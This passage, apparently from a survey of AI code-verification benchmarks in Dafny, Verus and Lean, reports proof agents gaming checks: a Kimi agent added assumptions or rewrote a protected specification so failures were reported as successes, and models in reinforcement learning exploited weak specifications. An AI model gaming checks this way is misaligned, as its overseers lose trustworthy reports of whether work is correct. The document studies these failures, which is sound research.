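In Dafny, models did well on sorting and basic data structures, but their success rates fell steeply on advanced data structures and graph algorithms. In Verus and Lean, they solved almost none of the tasks in those two harder categories. On the hardest graph problems, success rates were close to zero in all three languages.

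Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to properties that involve a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, every path from the root to the bottom must pass through the same number of black nodes. A rotation rearranges a few neighbouring nodes, and a model can often prove that it preserves their order. But to prove that an insertion is correct, the model has to show that every path still has the right number of black nodes, including paths that the insertion never touched. Dafny's automation helps little here because the model still has to find the right invariant, so the choice of language has made little difference on these problems so far.

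Models also recover from failure more easily in Dafny. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny pass rate between its first attempt and its last, and it improved steadily in Verus too. In Lean it ended with only seven accepted solutions, so revising failed attempts cannot have added many. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving after about three rounds in every language.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether GPT-OSS-120B did better with independent tries than with chains of attempts, for the same total number of attempts. In a chain, the model sees the verifier's error messages before trying again. With 30 attempts, for instance, it could make 30 independent tries or two chains of 15. The chains did no better than the independent tries and often did worse. Error messages seem to help only models that are good enough to use them.

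The errors that remained after each round differ by language:

| Language | Errors that persist | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | failed proofs, after early syntax and type errors disappear | finding the right invariants and assertions |
| Verus | syntax and type errors, through all 15 rounds | following the rules of Rust and Verus together |
| Lean | invented theorem names and failed proofs | finding a suitable theorem or tactic and applying it |

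These results are for Gemini 3 Flash. The model soon writes Dafny programs in which only the reasoning is wrong, but it often never gets that far in Verus. This contrast looks a little sharper than it is because Zhao and colleagues count a file with several kinds of error under syntax or types if it has an error of either kind. A Verus program that does not parse may also have a bad invariant, which would show up only after the model had fixed the syntax.

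### Separating the causes

Dafny and Verus both rely on the Z3 solver, though in somewhat different ways, so automation is unlikely to explain why the two strongest models in ALGOVERI scored 16 and 31 points lower in Verus than in Dafny. The main cause is probably the demands of the Verus language or the models' limited training on Verus code.

The maximum-flow task shows how the demands differ even when the specifications match. In all three languages, the graph has at most 1,000 nodes and every edge can carry at most 100,000 units. The flow out of one node is then at most

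$$1{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 10^8,$$

which fits comfortably in the 64-bit integer that the Verus program returns. Dafny and Lean programs have no use for this limit, since their integers cannot overflow. In Verus, the model has to show that every sum it computes along the way stays in range, so it needs more invariants to solve the same problem.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how heavy such demands are, though it does not involve Verus. The team used a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust solutions to LeetCode programming problems into Lean. In the translation, an addition that might overflow returns either a number or a failure, and the proof has to rule out the failure. A loop becomes a function that passes along all the variables it changes. Writing to a vector produces a second function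 that rebuilds the whole vector, and the proof has to keep track of what stayed the same.

Their proof agent proved or refuted all 189 VERINA tasks in Lean, but it proved only 52.7% of 2,000 statements about the translated Rust programs, with 30 minutes for each. Both tests used the same language and agent, so the added difficulty must come from the programs and the statements. Machine-level detail may be one cause, but LeetCode problems may also be harder to begin with, and the team had deliberately asked for some false statements, which no agent could prove. The comparison therefore suggests that low-level code is harder to prove correct, but it doesn't show by how much.

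Bursuc et al. and Zhao et al. also blame the scarcity of Verus training code. The persistent syntax errors fit this explanation, but they would also occur if Verus were hard to write even with ample training data. Simple memorization of published programs does not explain Dafny's high rate. The Dafny versions of the APPS tasks were new in 2025, and the models solved 83% of them, compared with a reported 72% of tasks made from public Dafny programs. The published total implies that the latter figure is about 81%, which is still lower.

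Researchers could separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty by giving models the ALGOVERI tasks in Dafny with bounded integers. Dafny lets an author define integer types with a limited range, and then requires a proof that values stay within it. The verifier and the familiar syntax would stay the same, so any drop in the success rate would measure the effect of overflow checks. If the drop were small, most of the gap with Verus would have to come from ownership, the split between proof types and program types, and lack of practice.

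Most of the Lean tasks use unbounded integers, so machine-level detail doesn't explain the lower rates there. The competing explanations are that Lean's automation is weaker and that models have learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues think the training is the main cause. They also suggest that their set-up held the models back. A person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models got this information only five times per task. The instructions for Dafny and Verus included sample syntax, and they suggest that examples of newer tactics might have improved the Lean instructions.

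*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why skill in mathematics may not carry over to proving code correct. Textbooks and online discussions are full of informal proofs of theorems, so a model can learn to break a theorem into smaller steps. Hardly anyone writes out in prose why a particular program meets its specification. Each program also introduces its own functions, which no library has theorems about, and the tactics that finish such proofs differ from those common in mathematics.

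Li and colleagues tested the effect of training on proofs about code by giving a model of 8 billion parameters about 430,000 examples of splitting up and completing such proofs. Their model proved 62.0% of 427 Lean tasks. The best of four provers trained on mathematics, the largest of which has 671 billion parameters, proved about 24%. Their model also searched differently, breaking each problem into lemmas over many steps, and the systems did not have equal computing power. The experiment shows that training and search together can make up for much of what Lean lacks in automation, but it does not show which of them helped more.

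The 427 tasks include the 77 from ALGOVERI, and the small model proved 48 of those, or 62.3%. In Lean, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 11.7%, but the small model had an easier task. GPT-5.2 had already written the programs and people had checked them, so the model only had to supply the proofs, and its score is not a vericoding result.

Lean's low rates also seem to depend on models having few attempts and little feedback. Proof agents that can run Lean as often as they like now solve nearly all of the easier tasks, so the explicit proofs Lean requires are not an insurmountable obstacle. They do take a model more time and computation, and in 2025 most models ran out of attempts before they could finish.

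### The case for Verus and Lean all the same

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons not to ask models to write everything in Dafny, even if models succeed most often in it.

Dafny's users have to trust the solver Z3, in which researchers have repeatedly found bugs, whereas Lean's users only have to trust its small kernel. This hardly matters for a game or a website, but it might for a system that guards against a hostile AI, which could look for a bug in Z3 and exploit it. As models get better at Lean proofs, this extra assurance takes less effort to get.

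Automatic solvers may also have limits that models cannot get around. When Z3 fails, it may never finish or may answer "unknown", and the proof writer has to guess which hint would help. In Lean, the proof writer can see exactly what remains to be proved and can always supply the next step by hand. Zhao and colleagues hope this will let future models solve the graph problems that current models fail in every tool. Their results offer little support for this, since the models did no better on those problems in Lean. Li and colleagues later succeeded with long proofs built from many lemmas, which is more encouraging.

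Their third reason is that Dafny's unbounded integers and garbage collector, though convenient, take up running time and memory that code inside an operating system or a network driver usually can't spare. The overflow checks and ownership rules that lower the Verus rate help make such code fast and safe, so the Verus rate is more useful than the higher Dafny rate to someone who needs a verified driver.

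## How far more attempts, better tools and training raise the rates

In the 2025 benchmark, a model usually had five attempts at a task and saw what was left to prove only after an attempt failed. The low rates in Lean and Verus may therefore reflect these limits more than the models' ability. Researchers have since let models run the verifier any number of times, mostly in Lean, and the rates have risen steeply. Training models on the verifier's results has also raised the rates, though from a lower starting point.

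### Failures on the same tasks

One way to get more attempts is to run more models. If the nine models' failures in Dafny had been independent, the chance of all nine failing on a task would be the product of their failure rates. The rates that Bursuc and colleagues report would then give a union of

$$1-(0.325\times0.331\times0.339\times0.354\times0.450\times0.470\times0.580\times0.618\times0.638)\approx 99.9\%,$$

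which leaves one or two of the 2,334 tasks unsolved. In fact about 415 remained. The same calculation overshoots in the other two languages as well.

| | Best single model | Union if failures were independent | Actual union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 99.9% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 84.2% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 49.2% | 26.8% |

The nine models tended to fail on the same tasks. Some overlap is inevitable because some tasks are harder than others, and some may be impossible because no program satisfies their specification. But the models also had the same instructions and the same few chances to see their errors, so they may have failed because the set-up lacked something they needed. In any of these cases, a tenth model in the same set-up would solve few more tasks, and better tools would help only with tasks that are possible.

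### What a proof agent does

A proof agent is a language model in a loop with tools. It writes part of a proof, runs Lean, reads the result and decides what to try next. The `Append` lemma from the addition task makes a small example. In Lean, it might read:

```
theorem val_append (r : List Int) (d : Int) :
    val (r ++ [d]) = val r + 2 ^ r.length * d
```

Suppose the agent starts an induction on `r`. Lean responds with the proof state, which lists what is known and what remains to be proved. For the inductive step it looks roughly like this:

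```
x d : Int
xs : List Int
ih : val (xs ++ [d]) = val xs + 2 ^ xs.length * d
⊢ val (x :: xs ++ [d]) = val (x :: xs) + 2 ^ (x :: xs).length * d
```

The line `ih` is the induction hypothesis, which is the lemma for the shorter list, and `⊢` marks the goal. The agent unfolds the definition of `val` and applies the hypothesis. If $n$ is the length of `xs`, the goal becomes

$$x + 2\,(\mathrm{val}(xs) + 2^{n} d) = x + 2\,\mathrm{val}(xs) + 2^{n+1} d.$$

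The agent might now try `omega`, which fails because the goal multiplies two variable quantities. It then searches Mathlib for a fact about powers and finds `pow_succ`, which turns $2^{n+1}$ into $2^n \cdot 2$. After that rewrite, `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, finishes the proof. Each step is easy, but a model that sees the proof state only five times has to guess most of them in advance, along with everything else in the file, and one wrong theorem name uses up an attempt.

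For a longer theorem, the agent can state the lemmas it needs, mark their proofs with `sorry`, and check that the main theorem follows from them. It then works on each lemma separately and may split it further. If a lemma is false or too hard, the agent drops it and tries another approach. The proof is complete when no `sorry` remains.

The MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes an agent of this kind. It splits problems recursively, looks up type signatures and relevant lemmas, and uses a separate component to stop unproductive lines of reasoning. On a pilot set of Lean tasks from the 2025 benchmark, the full system solved 69.2%, while the same underlying model with plain repair rounds solved 46.2%. Few other comparisons hold the model fixed. However, the pilot set may have had only 13 tasks, since nine and six successes would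 give these rates, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On VERINA, the agent solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

### CLEVER, from 1 problem to 59

The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adapts 161 short Python exercises to Lean and includes a handwritten reference specification for each. Each problem took 25 minutes on average, plus 15 minutes for a colleague's review.

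Each problem has two stages, and a model solves it only if Lean accepts the proofs from both. In the first, the model reads a description in ordinary language, writes its own specification, and proves that it is equivalent to the reference specification. In the second, the only stage that is vericoding, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference specification.

The reference specifications are deliberately hard to copy. Problem 53 is to add two numbers, x and y, and its reference specification requires that the result minus x minus y equals 0, instead of giving the formula x + y. It was also the only problem any system solved in the first evaluation. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, had 600 seconds per problem. The most problems any system passed was 3 in the first stage and 14 in the second, and different systems achieved these two results.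 A system that passed one stage on a problem rarely passed the other.

A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three proof agents on the same 161 problems. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Each had a tool that shows the proof state at any point in a file, a search tool for Mathlib, and written advice on Lean tactics. Each agent had one attempt at each step, during which it could run Lean freely. The time limit was one hour, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware.

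| Problems solved | Best in 2025 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program proved against the reference specification (of 161) | 14 | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Same, and own specification proved equivalent to the reference (of 161) | 1 | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved against the agent's own valid specification (of 157) | – | 151 | 142 | 118 |

Claude's 55 in the second row rose to 59 with an extra run in which it wrote several specifications per problem. The last row leaves out four problems that are impossible for reasons other than the reference specification.

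The first row is the one to compare with the vericoding rates, because the 2025 benchmark took its HumanEval tasks in Lean from CLEVER. The nine models in that benchmark together solved 13 of the 161 tasks, and the best, GPT-5, solved 6. Two agents have now each solved more than 100. The agents also worked under one stricter rule, because they had to prove the program as first written, whereas the 2025 models could revise program and proof together. Sosso and colleagues repaired some formatting errors and wrong test cases but did not change the specifications.

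### Better models or better tools

The agents had newer models as well as better tools, so either could explain the rise. Yao's experiment on other Lean tasks suggests that the rise came from how the agents worked. In that experiment, newer models without reasoning did about as well as the old ones, while an agent solved nearly all the tasks.

Sosso and colleagues also ran the older GPT-5.1 with the same tools on 16 randomly chosen problems. It completed 11 by the looser standard in the last row of the table, while GPT-5.4 completed 15. The difference was larger on individual proof steps, where GPT-5.1 succeeded on 31 of 80 and GPT-5.4 on 52. GPT-5.1 is closely related to GPT-5, which solved 6 of 161 problems in the 2025 benchmark, so its results here suggest that most of that low score came from the test's conditions. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.1 was proving programs against specifications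 it had written itself.

Extra time was probably a smaller factor. Claude's median time was about a minute and a half for a specification or program and just under seven minutes for a proof, so a typical program and its proof would fit within the ten minutes the original evaluation allowed for a whole problem. The models used their time differently, however. Claude took a median of 27 turns on a proof and GPT-5.4 took 36, where a turn might be an edit, a search or a look at the proof state.

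The models may have seen CLEVER in training, since it was public long before their release. But they had little to memorise, because only four of the programs had complete published proofs. GPT-5.1 also has a stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024, before CLEVER appeared.

Most of the evidence on extra attempts in Verus is about proving existing code. GPT-5.5's success rate at this task on VeriContest problems more than tripled between the first repair round and the tenth. In Verus vericoding, Zhao and colleagues found steady gains for a strong model but not for an open-weight one. The low Verus rates of 2025 therefore also depended on the number of attempts, though nobody has yet shown a rise in Verus vericoding as large as the one in Lean.

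Freer access to the verifier also gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. In early runs, Kimi added an assumption to the theorem it was supposed to prove or rewrote a protected specification, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers then added a check that restores the protected text and tells the agent to continue.

### Impossible tasks in CLEVER

Thakur and colleagues intended the 161 specifications in CLEVER to be complete and free of loopholes. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of them, and Thakur's team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

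Some specifications simply ask for the wrong thing. One requires the smallest prime in a list where the description asks for the largest, and another decrypts a message instead of encrypting it. The most common mistake in the use of Lean was to write "and" where "implies" was meant. Problem 49 asks for the remainder of $2^n$ after division by $p$, which makes sense only for positive $p$. The specification should have the form

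$$p > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \text{the result is correct},$$

but the reference requires both that $p > 0$ and that the result is correct. For $p = 0$ this is false whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. Fifteen problems have a mistake of this type. It can also make a specification too weak. In problem 110, where the answer is either YES or NO, a program that always answers YES passes.

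Two more problems involve open questions in mathematics. Problem 123 concerns the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd n by 3n + 1. Proving that the program works for every starting number would essentially require settling whether the sequence always reaches 1, which nobody knows.

These errors explain most of the failures that the three agents share. All three failed to prove a program against the reference on 52 problems, and 48 of those are among the 83 with a flawed reference or another defect that makes the proof impossible. At least one agent succeeded on 74 of the 78 sound problems. The unsolved Dafny tasks of 2025 may also include many impossible ones, but nobody has checked them in the same way, and their specifications came from other sources.

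The errors also raised some scores. Of the 104 programs that Claude proved against the references, 34 satisfy specifications that CLEVER now acknowledges are flawed. The results on the 78 sound problems are therefore more informative: Claude solved 70, GPT-5.4 solved 72 and Kimi solved 53.

### What counts as the right specification

CLEVER's own rule requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to the reference. No agent solved more than 59 problems under that rule, but Claude solved 151 under the looser standard. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that Claude Code "nearly saturates CLEVER", which is true only under the looser standard.

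Flawed references explain part of the difference, since a correct specification cannot be equivalent to an incorrect one. In another 13 problems, the description allows several readings, and the agents consistently chose a different one from the reference. For example, Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial. The agents' specifications required an exact root, while the reference allows an approximation within a tolerance that is not in the description.

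More attempts did little to close this gap. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write up to four specifications for each of 105 problems, covering all the reasonable readings it could find. Of the 290 it wrote, 15 proved equivalent to the reference specifications, covering 11 problems. Lean can check whether a proof is right, but it gives the agent no useful error message when the agent's reading of the problem differs from the benchmark's.

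The equivalence test has a weakness of its own. If $P(f,x)$ and $Q(f,x)$ express that program $f$ meets the two specifications on input $x$, then the model has to prove

$$\forall f.\;\bigl(\forall x.\,P(f,x)\bigr) \leftrightarrow \bigl(\forall x.\,Q(f,x)\bigr).$$

When no program can satisfy either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every $f$, so it holds even if the specifications have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

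The looser standard isn't fully reliable either, because the agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid. The researchers inspected Claude's judgments and found them sound. The CLEVER team reviewed the alleged errors and the 13 problems that could be read in several ways, but not whether the agents' own specifications were valid.

Miranda and colleagues give agents less help with the specification. Their agents must translate a Python program into Lean, decide which theorems to state about it, and prove them. Agents with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced files that all passed Lean's type checker, but their theorems scored at most 0.105 out of 1 for equivalence with theorems approved by human curators. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the equivalence, including that of its own theorems, so the exact score is uncertain. Some mismatches may also be defensible readings like those in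 CLEVER. Even so, better tools for proving do not bring the same improvement in deciding what to prove.

### Company claims on VERINA

VERINA's proof task is to prove existing code, and the best model in the original evaluation, with a single attempt per problem, managed 4.9%. In December 2025, Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced 96.8% for its system Aristotle. (The figure happens to match the model union on DafnyBench.)

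Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives the details behind the number. Of the 189 statements that a given program meets its specification, Aristotle proved 160 and disproved 23. Both count as resolved, so

$$\frac{160+23}{189} \approx 96.8\%, \qquad \frac{160}{189} \approx 84.7\%.$$

The second figure is the share it proved. Shanker (2025), a post for Lean users by a member of the company, gives the same counts, but its title, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, suggests that all of the 96.8% were proofs.

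Disproving a false statement is arguably the most useful thing a verifier can do for a programmer. One of the 23 programs returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the specification requires the number that appears first in the list to come first, so the answer must be [4, 1]. The program breaks the tie differently. Harmonic describes this as a bug in the algorithm in one place and as a badly stated specification in another. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a disproof shows only that the program and specification disagree.

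About 12% of VERINA's statements were false, but the share of wrong specifications may be smaller. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues found six faulty VERINA problems. Two needed repairs to the specification's logic, two lacked a precondition, and two needed repairs to the program itself. The count may be lower partly because they used a different version of the benchmark or searched less thoroughly.

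That experiment also independently tested Aristotle. Aristotle proved 132 of the 183 problems the researchers considered sound, while Claude Code with Opus 4.5 proved 136 and Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built on Claude Code, proved 159. Aristotle's result is well below the 160 that Harmonic reports, perhaps because the company gave it more time. But all three systems scored far above the original results, which supports the main point of Harmonic's announcement.

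Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* claims a score of 100% on VERINA for the company's system, Aleph. The company also says in a press release that the benchmark's authors independently confirmed the score, but VERINA has no public leaderboard on which to check this. If Harmonic's 23 disproofs are right, no system can prove all the statements in the version that Aristotle faced, so a score of 100% must include disproofs or refer to a corrected version. The score is plausible in that sense, since the agent of Ganguly and colleagues also proved or refuted all 189.

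### The price of another attempt

The formula $c/p$ for the expected cost of a solution, where $c$ is the cost of an attempt and $p$ is its chance of success, assumes that all attempts cost the same. In practice, failures cost more, because an agent stops when it finds a proof and otherwise continues until its time runs out. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude's proving attempts cost a median of $1.17, but an attempt that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11. Kimi's failures used 17 to 20 million tokens each, at least nine times as many as its typical successes.

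With a cost of $c_s$ for a success and $c_f$ for a failure, the expected cost becomes

$$c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f,$$

because there are on average $(1-p)/p$ failures before the first success. Taking $1.17 and $11 as rough values, a proof costs about $2.40 when $p$ is 90% and about $45 when it is 20%. On short programs, where the best agents usually succeed, proofs are cheap by the standards of human labour. On harder ones most of the money goes on failures, and on an impossible task there is no limit to what a persistent user could spend.

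An agent that recognises an impossible task can save much of this cost. Claude reported a problem with the specification, the program or the benchmark in 48 of its 161 attempts to prove programs against CLEVER's references. In 42 of those, it faulted the specification alone, and the reviewed list of errors supports all 42 reports. The nine models of 2025 had no way to report a problem, so they could only keep trying.

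### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Tools improve what a model can do with its existing skills, while training changes the skills themselves. A verifier makes training easier because it can score any number of attempts without human help. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes several answers to each task, the verifier checks them, and the training makes the successful answers more likely.

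The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* applies this to open-weight models and Dafny, with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization and some variants. In its basic form, the method compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

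Suppose that one of eight answers passes, and that a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failing answer about −0.4. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often when passes are rare. At a pass rate of 2.2% on every task, all eight answers would fail in about 84% of groups.

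The model therefore learns first from the tasks it can already pass occasionally, and the easiest of these often have a loophole. In the thesis's first experiment, on Dafny tasks made from APPS, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems.

A Lean example in Thakur and colleagues' paper shows how easily this can happen. It comes from FVAPPS, another collection made from APPS, and the task is to find the lowest cost of winning an election in which some voters want money and others will follow if enough people already support the candidate. The specification requires only that the cost is not negative, is no more than the price of buying everyone, and is 0 in a few simple cases. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a model in training would be rewarded for writing it.

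The thesis reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1% in a second experiment, which excluded tasks with weak specifications and let the model see the verifier's messages and revise its answer during training. This gain is smaller than the first but more credible, and a tripled success rate is still substantial. The two experiments used different tasks, so one can't subtract the rates to find how much of the first gain was due to loopholes.

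Training on formal mathematics, by contrast, seems to carry over poorly to proofs about code. Sosso and colleagues tested Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model trained to prove mathematical theorems. In a single attempt without feedback from Lean, it proved 34 of VERINA's 183 sound problems, one more than `grind`, an automatic Lean tactic that uses no language model. Li and colleagues' much smaller model, trained specifically on proofs about code and run with a search over lemmas, completed 54.0% of the proofs for CLEVER when given correct programs. General reasoning models completed at most 23.6% of the same proofs.

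Training of this kind needs many tasks with sound specifications, which are scarce. Models can generate more tasks, but the generated specifications may have loopholes. A loophole in a test inflates one score, but it does more harm in training because it teaches the model to look for other loopholes.

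## Whether a program that passes the verifier is right

A verifier compares a program with its specification and with nothing else. Let $P(x)$ be the precondition on an input $x$, $Q(x,y)$ the postcondition that relates the input to an output $y$, and $M(x)$ the program's output. An accepted proof establishes

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(x, M(x)).$$

The user wants the output to be right for every input that will occur. The proof guarantees this only if all those inputs satisfy the precondition $P$ and every output that satisfies the postcondition $Q$ is right. No verifier can check either condition, because what the user wants is usually written down only in ordinary language, if at all. If no input satisfies $P$, every program meets the specification.

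### A sorting task that the empty list solves

Task LC0033 in the 2025 benchmark, which comes from CLEVER, is to sort a list of whole numbers and remove duplicates. For the list [2, 1, 2] the right answer is [1, 2]. The Lean specification places this requirement on the input `l` and the output `result`:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

The sign ↔ means "exactly when", and it applies to everything that follows it inside the brackets. So a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. That sounds right, but Bursuc and colleagues print a model's solution that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. Lean accepts it, for these reasons:

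1. The empty list contains no numbers, so `x ∈ result` is false for every x.
2. Every x occurs zero times in the empty list, so `result.count x = 1` is false for every x, and so is the whole right-hand side.
3. Two false statements are equivalent, so the first clause holds for every x.
4. An empty list is sorted, so the second clause holds too.

The specification mistakenly puts "occurs once in the result" on the right of the ↔, so it requires a number to be in the result only if it is already there. It therefore allows any list of numbers from the input, as long as they are in ascending order and none repeats. A comment in the file gives a test whose expected output is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. For that test's input, the specification accepts any subset of these six numbers in ascending order, which makes 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of which is right.

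One way to repair the specification is to separate the two requirements:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧
(∀ x ∈ result, result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

For the input [2, 1, 2], the first clause now rules out the empty list and [1], the second rules out [1, 2, 2], and the third rules out [2, 1], so only [1, 2] is left. A more obvious repair, adding brackets around `x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l` in the original line, would fail because the specification would then require every whole number to occur once in the result, including numbers that are not in the input, and no program could satisfy it.

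### Flawed specifications in the 2025 benchmark

To find out how common such mistakes are, the team inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, about 120 in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

Two tasks printed in the paper show the difference. One is to compute the convolution of two lists, an operation used in signal processing that turns [1, 2] and [3, 4] into [3, 10, 8]. Its Lean specification fixes only the length of the result, so [0, 0, 0] would pass, and the Verus translation copies this weakness from the original. The other task has a Dafny specification that reads its input as lines of text but never defines how to split the text into lines. The language model that translated it into Verus supplied a function that always returns the single line "dummy" and declared every input valid, which made the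 task a different problem from the original.

The published rates remain correct as shares of the tasks that the models received. As Bursuc and colleagues point out, a flawed specification still makes a valid vericoding task, only not the intended one. A reader may still wonder how well the models did on the sound tasks alone. Let $r$ be the published rate, $s$ the share of flawed tasks among the solved ones, and $f$ the share of flawed tasks among all of them. The rate on sound tasks is then

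$$\frac{r(1-s)}{1-f}.$$

If flaws are equally common among solved and unsolved tasks, $s$ equals $f$ and the rate does not change. In the worst case, every flawed task was solved, so $f$ equals $rs$. With $s$ at 24%, the rate on sound tasks would then fall from 82% to 78% in Dafny, from 44% to 38% in Verus, and from 27% to 22% in Lean. The true rates could also be higher than the published ones, since some unsolved tasks are impossible.

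The inspection is too small to support more precise corrections. With 120 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%, rather than 24%. At 32%, the worst case would be 76%, 35% and 20%. The sample also gave every source equal weight, so the three Verus BigNum tasks that at least one model solved counted as much as the roughly 200 from APPS. The team found many weak specifications in Verus, so applying a single figure to all three languages probably leaves the Verus rate too high and the Dafny rate too low.

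The 24% matters more to someone who wants to use the programs than it does to the rates. For about one accepted program in four, the proof was about something other than the original problem. Not all of these programs are wrong, because a model may write a proper sorting program even when the specification would accept the empty list, but the proof gives the user no reason to believe it did.

### When the model writes the specification too

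In end-to-end generation, a model can also produce a program with hardly any specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three ways in which verified code generation can fail:

- The verifier rejects the program.
- The verifier accepts it, but the proof does not refer to the specification.
- The proof does refer to the specification, but the specification does not express what the user wanted.

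Their test for the second failure applies to Dafny projects that keep the specification and the program in separate files. A method passes if at least one of its postconditions uses a function or predicate from the specification file. The test checks only names, so it takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it can wrongly fail or pass a method. The earlier square-root method would fail because its postcondition `r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)` uses no named function, even though it completely determines the answer. A method whose postcondition uses a predicate from the specification file that is always true would pass.

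Vempaty and colleagues audited a method that Yue Li and two co-authors published in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They rebuilt the method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three collections of Python exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
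| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Programs that pass the ordinary tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

The contrast between 99.1% and 1.9% is the paper's main result, but the third row is better evidence because it does not depend on where the postcondition is written. About nine in ten accepted programs have no postcondition at all. Dafny still proves that such a program terminates and never reads outside a list, but it does not prove that the program's answer is correct. Acceptance therefore falls by only seven points from the first collection to the last, while the share of programs that pass the tests falls by 37 points.

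This may simply be because the model imitated the example in its prompt. Vempaty and colleagues copied that example from the original paper. It is a method without a postcondition, followed by a list of expected results. Dafny assumes these results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. They object to summarising the original method's output by the share of programs that Dafny accepts, not to the method itself.

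This finding does not carry over to vericoding, where the postcondition is part of the task. The model cannot remove it, so it can't pass by proving nothing about the answer unless the benchmark already allows that. The third failure remains possible. In LC0033, the faulty specification is fixed in advance, and the proof refers to every part of it.

Vempaty and colleagues measured the third failure with their own system, which rejects any program that fails the name test. On 208 simple exercises in Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. These failures could come from weak specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, or the tests themselves, and the totals do not show which cause is the most common. The specification was often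 faulty even when the program passed the tests. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed, only 535 also passed all of VeriContest's checks, which include testing whether the model's postcondition accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

*VerifyThisBench* is a harder test of the same ability. Deng and colleagues took 154 tasks from the VerifyThis competitions of 2011 to 2024 and described them in ordinary language. They then asked nine models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of that generation) to write the specification, code and proof in each of seven verification tools. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with a success rate of 3.62% at the first attempt and 9.37% after four rounds of feedback.

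Deng and colleagues also asked each model whether its accepted specifications matched the problem. On average, the models answered yes for only 43% of them. GPT-4o answered yes for none of its 20 accepted solutions in Verus, and Llama 3.3 for one of its 27. A model's assessment of its own work is weak evidence, but the team checked some of the answers by hand and found those of most models trustworthy. The exception was o3-mini, which answered yes for 82% of its accepted solutions. Excluding o3-mini, Claude had the most accepted solutions that it also rated as matching the problem, at 3.6% of all tasks.

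Newer models do better, though GPT-5.5 still got only 57% of the VeriContest specifications right.

### Measuring what a specification leaves open

The flawed absolute-value, sorting and convolution specifications all allow more than one output for the same input. A verifier can test for this without information about what the user wants.

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, turned this idea into what they call the equivalence score. Suppose that a method returns the larger of two numbers a and b, but its only postcondition is `max >= a`. Their script generates a second method for Dafny to check:

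```
method Check_Max_Spec(a: int, b: int) returns (max: int)
{
  max := *;                // any value at all
  assume max >= a;         // that satisfies the postcondition
  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == max;     // must equal the program's output
}
```

Dafny rejects the last line because, for a = 1 and b = 2, the postcondition allows any number from 1 up. Adding the postconditions `max >= b` and `max == a || max == b` leaves only one possible value, and the check then succeeds. A program gets the equivalence score if it meets its specification and passes this second check.

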